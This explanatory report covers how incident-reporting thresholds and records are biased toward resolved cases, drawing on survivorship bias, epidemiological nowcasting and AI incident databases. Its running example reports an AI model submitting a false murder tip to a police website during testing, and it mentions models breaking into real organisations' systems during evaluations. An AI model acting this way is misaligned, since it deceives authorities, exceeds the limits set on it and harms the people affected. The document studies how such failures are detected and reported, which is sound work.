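# Setting incident-reporting thresholds when records are biased toward resolved cases

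## What is a reporting threshold, and which events never reach the record?

A reporting threshold is the rule that decides which safety events an organisation must report to an authority. Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity all have such rules, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set them for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A threshold should capture the events that matter without overwhelming the authority with trivial reports, and the people who set it usually rely on records of past events. These records consist mostly of resolved cases, which are events that someone detected, explained and closed. They include few or no events that nobody noticed, that somebody noticed but kept quiet about, or that investigators still have open.

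In 2026, two organisations had traces of an AI model's misbehaviour in their files for more than two months, but neither had an entry recording it as such. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test of the model on randomly selected web pages. CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the testing process behind it, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that they then found the submission in the site's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

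### The terms, applied to the tip

An incident is an unwanted safety or security event, whether or not it caused harm. Sources differ on whether dangerous conditions also count. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) includes dangerous situations as incidents, alongside near misses and accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word only for events and calls a standing dangerous condition an "issue". Laws often define incidents more narrowly than either paper.

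A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through recovery or luck. For example, an Anthropic AI model made a false tip in an unsolved Philadelphia murder. Detectives might have spent time on an invented witness if the tip had not been marked as spam. It is hard to say whether this was recovery or luck, because officials did not explain why the tip went to spam (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

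A precursor is an event or condition that makes a serious accident more likely. Analysts often measure it by the probability of the accident given the precursor. Here the precursor was a gap in the design of the test. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or make purchases, among other things, but had not forbidden it to submit forms on live websites. That gap existed on every run, including those where nothing went wrong.

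For the 72 days between 18 July and 28 September, the tip was a silent failure, meaning a failure that nobody responsible has noticed yet. Silent failures do particular damage because their cause stays in place, and here Anthropic shut down the testing process only when it found the tip. The case is still unresolved. Anthropic has said its view may change with further analysis, and the police intend to review the company's report, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

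### The five parts of a threshold

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Philadelphia had this rule: a developer whose model submits false information to a public authority, in a way that could mislead an investigation, must notify that authority within 72 hours of discovering it. The rule has five parts:

- the type of event (false information sent to a public authority);
- the severity (it could mislead an investigation);
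- the knowledge trigger, which is the state of knowledge that starts the clock (discovery);
- the deadline (72 hours);
- the party who must report (the developer).

A small change to any one of them can change whether the tip counts. If the severity clause reads "misled" instead of "could mislead", the tip does not count, because no investigator saw it. It also does not count if the reportable type is unauthorised access to a computer system. If the website's operator has the duty to report, no report arrives, because the police did not know they had anything to report.

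Outsiders most easily overlook the knowledge trigger. With discovery as the trigger, notice would have been due on 1 October, and the call of 7 October would have been six days late. Some rules start the clock only at a finding of materiality, when the organisation concludes that the event is important enough to matter to the recipient. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", so under that trigger the clock might never have started. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting "unacceptable", a criticism that combines two delays. Of the 81 days before the police heard, 72 were detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery, so a deadline that runs from discovery governs only the other nine.

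Wei and Heim's framework for designing reporting systems has seven dimensions. Three overlap with the parts above: who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, and how far the risk has materialised (from a hazard to actual harm). The other four are the policy goal, whether reporting is mandatory, the anonymity of reporters, and what the recipient does afterwards. The framework has no separate dimension for the trigger or the deadline, which seems a real omission for AI, given lags like this one. A rule can leave the same parts open. On 9 October US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Ghaffary's account in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* gives a reporter, a recipient and a broad incident type, but no severity line, trigger or deadline.

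### From event to complete record

After an event happens, someone has to detect it, recognise it as a safety matter, trace it to its source, judge that it meets the reporting threshold, report it, and then investigate and close it. Events drop out at every step, and each step loses a different kind of information.

The number of lost events is hardest to estimate at the detection stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did, from cybersecurity evaluations. The scan found three break-ins to real organisations' systems, but it had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth break-in, from January 2026, came to light no earlier than August. Anthropic was searching its own logs for a known kind of event and still missed one, and when nobody searches, both the event and its cause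 are lost from the record.

An incident can go unrecognized even when the evidence is in plain view. The police website had the tip and had correctly sorted it as junk, but nobody reads spam for signs of AI failure, so its significance was missed. Incidents can also go unrecognized when they are recorded as ordinary software bugs or user complaints.

The police had almost no way to trace the tip, because it read as if a member of the public had written it and the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank. The victim of such an event has evidence of the effect and the developer has evidence of the cause, and an investigator needs both to attribute the event to the right system. Wei and Heim make a related point with an emergency-room study in which healthcare staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers identified others.

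The threshold applies only at the next step, when someone judges whether an event meets it. Some events are excluded on purpose, since that is what a threshold is for. But the organisation with the most to lose usually makes the judgement, and if it keeps no record of what it ruled out, nobody can check its decisions later. People can also disagree about severity. The police accepted that their safeguards had limited the impact of the tip but still stressed the seriousness of an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide, whereas Anthropic looked mainly at what had resulted. A severity threshold can narrow a search as well as a report. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its scan to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That result is informative about break-ins, but it does not show how many lesser events, comparable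 to the police tip, were in the same logs.

An organisation that knows an event is reportable may still not report it, report it late, or leave out details. Anthropic withheld the names of most affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case as a result. That choice is defensible, but it makes the record less complete. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports an AI systems expert's suspicion that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, though he gives no count. Better monitoring would address the undetected incidents, and a legal duty to report would address the undisclosed ones.

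Investigation comes last. Investigators can fill in the cause, severity and remedy only near the end, so an analyst who keeps only complete records discards every case that is still open.

The recording probability for a given kind of event is the chance that such an event enters the record. Because the steps are sequential, modest losses compound. If 80% of events passed each of the six steps after the event itself, only about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) would become complete records.

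### Three groups that go missing

Near misses that somebody noticed but did not report are the easiest missing events to find out about, because a person already knows about them. Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied such events at a Dutch chemical plant with an unusually good reporting culture, where 200 employees and contract workers filed about two reports a day under a guarantee against punishment. The researchers asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days and note each time they recovered from a mistake of their own. Twenty-one operators described 33 recoveries and said they would have reported three of them to the plant's normal system. They judged that, without the recovery, the consequences of the others would on average have been as serious as those of the incidents the plant normally recorded. The study is small and covers one shift at one site,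 but there is little reason to expect a plant with a worse reporting culture to do better.

Three in 33 is 9%, whereas Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chance of an event being recorded depends heavily on the kind of event. Unlike a bird strike, which often leaves marks that several people can see, a mistake that an operator corrects a minute later leaves nothing.

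Diaries don't capture silent failures, because nobody notices anything to write down. Only a search of the right logs can find them, and only if those logs still exist. Open cases are known and often already have an entry, so the remedy is to wait for them to be resolved, or to count them as open in the meantime. An event can move between groups. The tip was a silent failure until 28 September and has been an open case since.

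### Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a selection step as if they represented all cases. The standard example comes from the Second World War. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote a series of memoranda on damage to aircraft. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Wald wanted to know the probability that a hit would bring a plane down, but analysts could count hits only on the planes that came back.

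In Wald's worked example, 400 planes go out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Wald assumed that every plane that wasn't hit came home, so 80 planes must have been hit, and 20 of those were lost. In the simplest version, he also assumed that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then a fraction *q* of all those that would have taken exactly one hit if no hit had been fatal, the 20 with two hits are a fraction *q*² of their group, and so on. Dividing each number by its fraction and adding the results must give 80, which makes *q* about 0.85. A single hit therefore brought down a plane about 15% of the time. Wald then did the same for separate parts of the aircraft, such as the engines and the fuselage, for which he also needed the distribution of hits over the plane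 if none were fatal.

In later retellings, officers want to put armour where the returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to put it where there are none. The story usually comes with a drawing of a plane covered in red dots. The memoranda consist of algebra and tables and record no such confrontation, and the dots are made-up data from long afterwards. The moral is reasonable but incomplete, because Wald's method depends on comparing observed hits with expected hits, and the anecdote leaves out the expected hits.

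Incident records are like the returning planes because whether a failure gets recorded is related to what the records are used to study. A monitor that catches clumsy failures produces a record of clumsy failures, and the failures it misses may work quite differently.

The comparison with Wald's planes is limited because nobody knows how many silent failures there are. Wald knew exactly how many planes were missing because someone had counted the 400 that went out, and his calculation cannot start without that count. The direction of the bias can differ too. Wald's missing planes were the worst outcomes, whereas the events missing from safety records are often the ones that ended harmlessly, because a disaster on the ground is hard to hide. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite work by Lawton and Parker on health professionals, who were more likely to report when a patient had come to harm and likely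 to let near misses go. A blank area of an incident database may therefore mean danger, safety or that nobody was watching, so it would be a mistake to apply the advice about armour and treat every blank as dangerous. People also decide whether to file an incident report, partly by reference to the reporting rule, whereas a pilot shot down over Germany had no choice about being left out of the data.

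### Thresholds and the records they produce

Regulators set reporting thresholds using records that earlier thresholds produced, which makes the process circular. When no rule covers a type of event, the record contains few entries for it. The event then looks rare, which becomes a reason to leave it out of the next rule.

This happened on a small scale at the Dutch plant. When the researchers first reviewed 50 of its reports, they found very few about operators' own errors. Operators later said they didn't report such errors partly because they thought the system was not meant for that kind of event. A manager who relied only on the reports would have had no reason to correct that belief.

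The police tip fits the same pattern. An official who looked on 17 July for cases of AI agents sending false tips to the police would probably have found none, since Mint describes this one as reportedly the first known. Anthropic's scan of cybersecurity evaluations could not have found it either, because the tip came from a test of ordinary web tasks. It emerged in late September during the company's review of its own test records, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*.

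Making a type of event reportable also raises its count, because organisations build forms and monitors for it. The increase can look like growing danger when only the probability of recording an event has changed. To tell the two apart, a regulator needs information that the threshold did not shape, such as a confidential diary or a search of old logs that isn't limited to events already listed as reportable.

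## What does the missing part of a record do to counts, rates and severity?

If *N* events of one kind happen and each has probability *p* of being recorded, the record will hold *N* × *p* entries on average. Someone who has only the record can estimate this product, but not *N* or *p* separately.

An event has to pass every stage to enter the record, so its chance of being recorded is *p* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ, where each *s* is the chance that an event reaching a stage passes it. Epidemiologists use the same model for disease. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, draw it as a pyramid with all infections at the base and reported cases at the tip. In their illustration, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek healthcare, and 55% of those end up in the official figures. Just under 30%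 of infections are therefore reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,400 infections.

### A worked example

If every event had the same chance of being recorded, every count would be too low but the proportions would be right. In practice, more severe events are usually more likely to be recorded, so the proportions are wrong too. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of event | Events that happened | Recording probability | Expected entries | Share of events | Share of record |
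|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 900 | 5% | 45 | 90% | 50% |
| Minor harm | 90 | 40% | 36 | 9% | 40% |
| Serious harm | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 9% | 90 | 100% | 100% |

Serious harm makes up 10% of the record but only 1% of events. The size of this distortion depends on the ratio between recording probabilities. Serious harms are 18 times as likely as near misses to enter this record (90% against 5%), so it contains one serious harm for every five near misses, when the true ratio is one to 90.

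If the organisation then runs a campaign that doubles the recording of near misses to 10%, the record grows from 90 entries to 135, and the share involving serious harm falls from 10% to under 7%. A manager might conclude that incidents had risen by half and become milder, although the incidents themselves had not changed. The same 135 entries would appear if recording had stayed at 5% and near misses had doubled to 1,800. Analysing the entries cannot show which of these happened unless they contain some other clue, such as a new reporting form.

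Less severe road injuries are less likely to be recorded, much as in the invented example. In *Incomplete Accident Reporting*, Elvik and Mysen (1999) combined 49 studies from 13 countries and found that official statistics included about 95% of fatal injuries, 70% of serious injuries, 25% of slight ones and 10% of very slight ones. For injuries treated in hospital, the level ranged from 21% in one country to 88% in another, so two countries with the same number of these injuries could publish figures that differ by a factor of four. Official statistics very rarely included accidents in which a cyclist fell without hitting another vehicle.

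### Dividing by the recording probability

If the recording probabilities are known, dividing each count by its probability corrects for the missing records. This gives 45 ÷ 0.05 = 900 near misses, 36 ÷ 0.40 = 90 minor harms, and 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10 serious harms. Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and epidemiologists call the inverse of the probability a multiplication factor. Each recorded near miss has a factor of 20, so it represents itself and 19 unrecorded ones.

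Large correction factors also magnify errors in the estimated probability of recording. An analyst who thinks that 4% of near misses enter the record estimates a total of 1,125, and one who thinks that 6% do estimates 750. The same error of one percentage point hardly matters for serious harm, where 89% and 91% both give an estimate very close to 10. If the analyst knows only that between 2.5% and 10% of near misses enter the record, the estimate ranges from 450 to 1,800, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

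Chance adds to the uncertainty even when the probability of recording is known exactly. If each of 900 near misses independently has a 5% chance of being recorded, the number of entries will typically differ from 45 by six or seven, and multiplying by 20 to estimate the total turns that into an error of about 130 events. Hauer and Hakkert's *Extent and some implications of incomplete accident reporting* gives a general version of this result for road safety. The variance of a safety estimate, a measure of how widely it scatters, appears to be inversely proportional to the square of the proportion of accidents reported, so halving that proportion would quadruple the variance.

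A correction factor estimated in one place or period may not suit another. Gibbons and colleagues reviewed published factors for two common gut infections, salmonellosis and campylobacteriosis, and found that they varied between the diseases, between countries and within each of them. They also note that cases are more likely to appear in the statistics in outbreak years, when doctors and the public are alert. A factor estimated in a quiet year would therefore overcorrect in a year of heavy publicity.

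Dividing a count by the recording probability fails for events that are never recorded, because zero entries multiplied by any factor is still zero. A very low probability is nearly as bad. If ten serious silent failures each have a 1% chance of detection, there is about a 90% chance that the record contains none of them. An analyst needs evidence from outside the record to learn anything about such events. One way to get it is capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two searches.

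### Events that have not been found yet

Some missing events will turn up later, as the Philadelphia tip did. Because events are often detected late, the most recent part of any record is the least complete. Statisticians call this right truncation because events that will be discovered after today, to the right on a timeline, are missing from the record.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let events happen at a steady rate, and let each undiscovered event have the same chance of discovery in every month, however long it has been waiting. Lags then follow an exponential distribution with some mean *m*. An event that happened *a* months ago has been found by now with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/*m*). Averaging this over all ages from zero to *T* months gives the share of the last *T* months' events that somebody has already found:

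1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

If failures take six months on average to be found, about 8% of those from the last month have been found so far, compared with 57% from the last year and 75% from the last two years. An organisation with ten failures every month would have found, on average, 8.5 from the month a year ago but only 0.8 from the month just ended. A plot of these by date of occurrence would show a tenfold improvement, even though the failure rate had not changed.

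The lags are biased in the same way. Any failure from the last 12 months that has already been found must have had a lag of less than 12 months. In the model, the failures found from the past year have an average lag of about 2.9 months, less than half the true mean of six, because the average leaves out failures with long lags that have not been found yet. An organisation that relied on this average could easily underestimate the problem and wrongly conclude that it usually catches failures within three months.

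### Nowcasting

Public health agencies face this problem every week because hospitals and laboratories take days or months to send in their cases. The statistical correction, called nowcasting, estimates how many events have happened but not yet reached the record. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version based on the chain ladder, a method also used for insurance claims.

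The analyst arranges past reports in a table with a row for each date of occurrence and a column for each length of delay. Older rows are complete, but recent rows have gaps because the longer delays have not yet elapsed. In Johnson and colleagues' example, five earlier dates had 15 cases that arrived with no delay and 11 that arrived one step later, a ratio of 1.36. The latest date has four cases so far, so the analyst expects 4 ÷ 1.36, or about three more, at the next step. Filling the remaining gaps in the same way gives an estimate of the whole delay pattern. If 40% of cases normally arrive without delay, four cases today imply an eventual total of 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10. To estimate the likely error, the analyst repeats the calculation using only the data available at earlier dates and compares the results with what later arrived.

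This version works only if delays follow the same pattern now as in the recent past. In *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) report that test processing took a day longer from 30 June 2022, so they had to add a day to the older data for the model to learn the current delay. They could make that adjustment only because they worked closely with the people who processed the data. They did not correct for a second, more difficult change. As cases rose, health teams stopped insisting on a questionnaire, and the share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from over 90% to around 50%. The nowcast could fill in only those missing dates that would eventually be recorded.

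Nowcasters must also choose a maximum delay, after which they treat a row as complete. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* suggests that the delays seen so far can guide the choice, but that it should ultimately depend on knowledge of the reporting system. This is a serious obstacle for AI incidents because developers often find old failures in batches, when they decide to search, so the delay depends more on the date of the search than on the event. A nowcast fitted to the months before a search would miss the failures the search was about to find, and one fitted just afterwards might predict far more reports than actually arrive. The method also can't account for failures that no search will ever find, since they have no reporting delay to model.

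### Counting only closed cases

Epidemics are the best-studied example of the errors caused by leaving out open cases, because early in an outbreak most patients are still ill, but people already want to know what proportion will die.

There are two obvious ways to calculate that proportion. One divides deaths by all known cases, which treats everyone still in hospital as a survivor. The other divides deaths by closed cases (deaths plus recoveries), which assumes that patients still in hospital will die in the same proportion as those whose outcome is known. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues tested both on Hong Kong's 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory infection, in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (2005).

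Dividing deaths by all reported cases underestimated the fatality rate of SARS early in the outbreak. In the first weeks of the global outbreak, this calculation gave 3–5%. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Galvani, Lei and Jewell, 2003) cites World Health Organization totals of 552 deaths among 7,447 cases by 12 May, or 7.4%. Ghani and colleagues give worldwide totals of 774 deaths among 8,098 cases, or 9.6%. Most of the rise came from deaths among patients who had been counted as cases weeks earlier, but it persuaded some people that the virus was becoming more lethal.

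Deaths divided by closed cases came close to the eventual figure at most dates, but for a reason specific to SARS in Hong Kong. Patients who died and patients who recovered both spent 23 days in hospital on average, so neither group's cases closed much sooner than the other's. The estimate was still too low once, on 16 April, when the true value lay outside its margin of error. The method also leaves out most cases early on. In the first week of April, when the epidemic was already declining, 86% of outcomes were still unknown.

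Rates based only on closed cases can be badly misleading when one outcome takes longer to reach than the other. *Estimating Case Fatality and Case Recovery Rates of COVID-19* (Khafaie and Rahim, 2021) applied two formulas to the same data from 72 countries and reported fatality rates of 6.22% and 21.20% for April 2020. The second formula evidently counted only closed cases, since its death and recovery rates add up to about 100%. Neither figure is a good guide to the risk of dying from an infection, partly because many mild infections were never recorded.

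Ghani and colleagues' own method includes open cases for as long as they have been followed. For each day after admission, they calculate what fraction of the patients still in hospital died that day and what fraction went home. They combine these daily fractions to get the probabilities of having died and of having recovered by the longest stay observed so far. Their estimate is the probability of death divided by the sum of the two. When outcomes are unknown for more than about 60% of patients, they advise giving a range instead. The lower end assumes that all patients whose outcomes can't yet be determined from the data will recover, and the upper end assumes that they will all die.

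In safety investigations, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction to COVID-19, because serious cases tend to take longest to close. Suppose an organisation logs 100 incidents in a quarter, ten of which will turn out to be serious. It closes the 90 trivial ones within a month and needs half a year for the others. At the end of the quarter, serious incidents are 0% of closed cases and also 0% of all cases, since nobody has confirmed one yet. Both figures are too low, but the true figure lies within the range from 0% (if none of the ten open cases is serious) to 10% (if all are). An organisation that counts its open cases can publish this range without extra work.

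### Which way the error runs

Statisticians can often tell that a record is biased but not in which direction. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) describes two biases that move early fatality estimates in opposite directions. Severe cases are more likely to reach the database, which raises the estimate. Deaths are recorded later than cases, which lowers it, especially in a fast-growing epidemic. If deaths are recorded three weeks after cases and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power 3/2). In the 2009 influenza pandemic, early estimates ranged from below the level of ordinary seasonal flu to around 1%, about half the fatality rate of the 1918 pandemic. Much of that range came from analysts disagreeing about which bias mattered more.

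Safety records have a similar pair of opposing errors. Missing near misses make the average event look worse than it is, as in the first invented example, where serious harm was 1% of events but 10% of entries. Missing silent failures make the system look safer than it is. If that example also had 20 serious failures that nobody had noticed, the record would still show nine serious harms, and dividing by 90% would still give ten, but the true number would be 30. The record would still overstate the severity of the average event, while missing 21 of the 30 serious harms.

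Silent failures also make safeguards look more effective than they are. If a monitor stops 45 harmful actions and users later report five that it missed, it seems to catch 90%. If it also missed another 50 that nobody noticed, it catches 45%. This is perhaps the most dangerous form of the error, because a high apparent catch rate gives people a reason to stop looking for missed cases.

Missing records can also bias comparisons between groups in either direction. Lipsitch and colleagues constructed a population of 2,000 patients in which 60% of those in hospital and 80% of those outside it die, so the risk in hospital is 0.75 times the risk outside. When they changed only each type of patient's chance of entering the database, the ratio fell to 0.67 in one case, which exaggerates the benefit of hospital, and rose to 0.87 in another, which understates it. A regulator comparing two developers'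 incident records has the same problem. The developer with more serious incidents on file may have worse models, better monitoring or a legal department more willing to disclose incidents, and the regulator cannot tell which from the files alone.

### Public databases of AI incidents

The best-known public record of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built from published reports. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the database's count at 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

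An event gets into the AI Incident Database only if someone detects it and traces it to an AI system, a journalist or researcher writes about it, and someone submits the article to the editors. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as representative of "public incidents" and not of all incidents known in the industry. For the first large batch of entries, a research assistant searched Google for key terms, read the promising links on the first three pages of results and left out, among other things, cases without real harm, so near misses would have had little chance of being included.

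The editors now define an incident more broadly, as an alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). But a near harm still needs a published account to be recorded, and few newspapers report on things that almost happened. A failure that appears only in a developer's logs has no chance of being recorded until the developer discloses it.

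Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) links the growing counts to wider deployment, which is plausible. If that is the whole explanation, the technology need not have become more dangerous to use. Incidents per use would have fallen if use grew by more than 55% in the same year, but neither the database nor its users have a reliable count of uses. Press interest may also have grown, and so may the effort that goes into the database, which depends on very few people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent in only one. The most active were current or former editors. The annual count could change if those few people had more or less time to spare.

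The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, with what AI News describes as a broader automated pipeline. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, whereas the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. The periods differ, and the definitions may too, but Paeth and colleagues say that the two projects index similar public reports. The actual number of AI incidents did not rise more than tenfold between 2025 and January 2026, so most of the gap must come from how the trackers collect and count incidents.

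Late entries affect these databases as well. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives a 2025 count of 346, which is 16 fewer than Stanford HAI's figure. The two counts may have used different cut-off rules, but late additions are a likely cause, since Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the database's totals for past years keep changing. Comparing a year that has just ended with one that has had an extra 12 months to collect entries tends to understate growth. This bias makes the 55% rise too small, though several others may make it too large.

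What counts as one incident is also partly an editorial choice. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of fraud. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The same question arises on a larger scale with chatbot errors, because a mistake that is rare for each user can still affect thousands of people. The database groups near-identical cases as variants of a known incident. This keeps it manageable, but its total is therefore not a count of people harmed.

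The mix of entries reflects what victims notice and newspapers print. In the Voice&Data figures, 179 of the 346 incidents involved deepfakes (synthetic voices, images or video that impersonate someone). A person who loses money to a fake Elon Musk usually finds out, and the story is easy to tell. The topics also vary widely. The AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, includes the case of a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Such cases matter, but they are little help in estimating how often a frontier model does something its developer did not intend.

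Incident counts are also unreliable for ranking products by safety. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 2025 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, while most entries named no system. A product with many more users would probably appear more often even if it were safer per use, and news outlets are more likely to run a story about a well-known product.

Severity ratings have the same problems, because even perfect ratings would describe only the incidents that were recorded. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate every incident in the database for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. It reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also acknowledges sampling bias, calls the trends indicative, and notes that the scale leaves out harms that build up over many events,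 such as job losses.

Developers could supply some of what the press leaves out. Since 2023 the editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident, but Richards and colleagues found such a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. Entries for the rest rely on outside accounts, which rarely have enough technical detail to establish why the system failed.

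The rising counts still support some conclusions. If the entries are accurate, 362 is close to a minimum for 2025, and a single well-documented entry can prove that a type of failure happens. The database is also good evidence of what the public has heard about. Trends are most trustworthy for events that are nearly always recorded, such as fatal injuries in road statistics. Deaths would be the natural choice for AI too, but someone first has to connect each death to a system, and that connection may be disputed. OpenAI, for instance, denies that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a 16-year-old whose case is among the most widely reported in the database.

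## Why do people and organisations not report, and how can the missing share be estimated?

Correcting an incident count requires estimating the probability that an incident is recorded, which the records alone don't allow. People's reasons for not reporting are a useful start because they affect which events are missing. Fear mostly keeps people from reporting events that someone could be blamed for, while a narrow idea of what counts as an incident can leave whole categories unreported.

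### Fear, effort and futility

Van der Schaaf and Kanse found few studies of why individuals do not report incidents, but four groups of reasons recurred in them. People fear discipline or embarrassment, expect managers to ignore the report, accept incidents as part of the job, or find reporting too slow or difficult.

Fear biases the record toward errors that someone else witnessed. The review cites work by Elwell on flight crews, who may not report their errors because they feel embarrassed or expect punishment, and who are less likely to report an error that nobody else saw. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes are meant to reduce this fear. Studies of health care name the threat of litigation as another reason people don't report.

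The most thorough earlier study in the review is Clarke's 1998 survey of British train drivers. She gave them 12 realistic incidents, asked how likely they would be to report each one, and offered six possible reasons for not reporting. Two were about futility (nothing would be done, or managers would take no notice) and one was about paperwork. The others were that the driver would tell a colleague directly, that such incidents were part of the job, and that a report might get someone else into trouble. The incidents were dangerous situations, equipment failures and other people's errors. This leaves an obvious gap, because none was the driver's own mistake, where fear should matter most.

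People who expect little to come of a report are often right. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, followed up 40 harmful events that hospital staff had reported. Hospitals investigated 28 of them and changed a policy after five. Administrators also suspected that staff didn't report events because they lacked time or assumed a colleague would do it.

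### Not seeing the event as reportable

The diary study at the Dutch chemical plant is valuable because operators explained in their own words why they might not report events that had happened to them. For each recovery from a mistake, they recorded what had gone wrong, what could have followed, how they had corrected it, and whether they would normally have reported it. They would definitely have reported only three of the 33 recoveries, and they gave reasons for 25 of the other 30. Two coders identified 32 reasons and sorted them into six categories, agreeing on 28 before they discussed the rest.

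The operators wrote that they hadn't reported because the confusing situation was already known, the mistake had no consequences, or they had made the mistake and recovered from it themselves. One had been too busy. None mentioned fear or shame. These answers surprised the plant's managers and safety staff, some of whom had expected fear to be a major reason.

Fear may matter more in workplaces without this plant's guarantee against punishment, which had already removed much of it. Some operators may also have been unwilling to admit to fear, even in a confidential diary. Still, the result suggests that a promise of immunity will not get most near misses of this kind reported.

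Events in the plant's normal database had lasting effects more often than those in the diaries. Of the 50 database reports the researchers reviewed, 20 involved minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had persisted for a significant time. At most five of the 33 diary events led to any delay, loss or repair cost. People may be using the reporting system mainly for things that still need fixing.

An operator who reasons that a mistake had no consequences is close to treating a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers do this when chance helps to avert a failure, and that they feel safer afterwards. A near miss can lower perceived risk without changing the calculated risk. To isolate the effect, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants in one experiment data on past failures, but gave only some of them an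 extra paragraph about near misses. In another task, students entered daily operating decisions while viewing estimates of wheel damage.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) explain in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that some types of near miss make people complacent and others prompt them to act. They used scenarios such as an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. The difference seems intuitive, since a storm that turns away may reassure people while one that tears off half a roof may frighten them.

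This research has two limits as an explanation for missing reports. The experiments concern risky choices, and someone who takes more risk after a near miss might still report it. They also cover only chance escapes. Tinsley and colleagues explicitly exclude last-minute efforts to avert a crisis, whereas the operators' diaries consist entirely of recoveries. The usual definition of a near miss includes both chance escapes and recoveries, so each line of research covers only half of it.

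### Hospital reports compared with patients' records

The 2012 hospital study checked incident reporting systems against a separately compiled list of harmful events. HHS OIG randomly sampled 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then examined 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made an error. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event. Of the 293 events the hospitals answered about, the systems had captured 40, or 14%.

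Severity made little difference to reporting. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the reporting rates for temporary harm and for more serious events. The pattern for road injuries is quite different.

The kind of event mattered much more. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Infections are harder to recognise as incidents than falls because they develop over days and may look like part of the illness. Correcting these hospitals' records for severity alone would therefore give the wrong answer. Some administrators worried that the gaps in reporting were drawing resources towards falls and away from harder problems such as blood clots.

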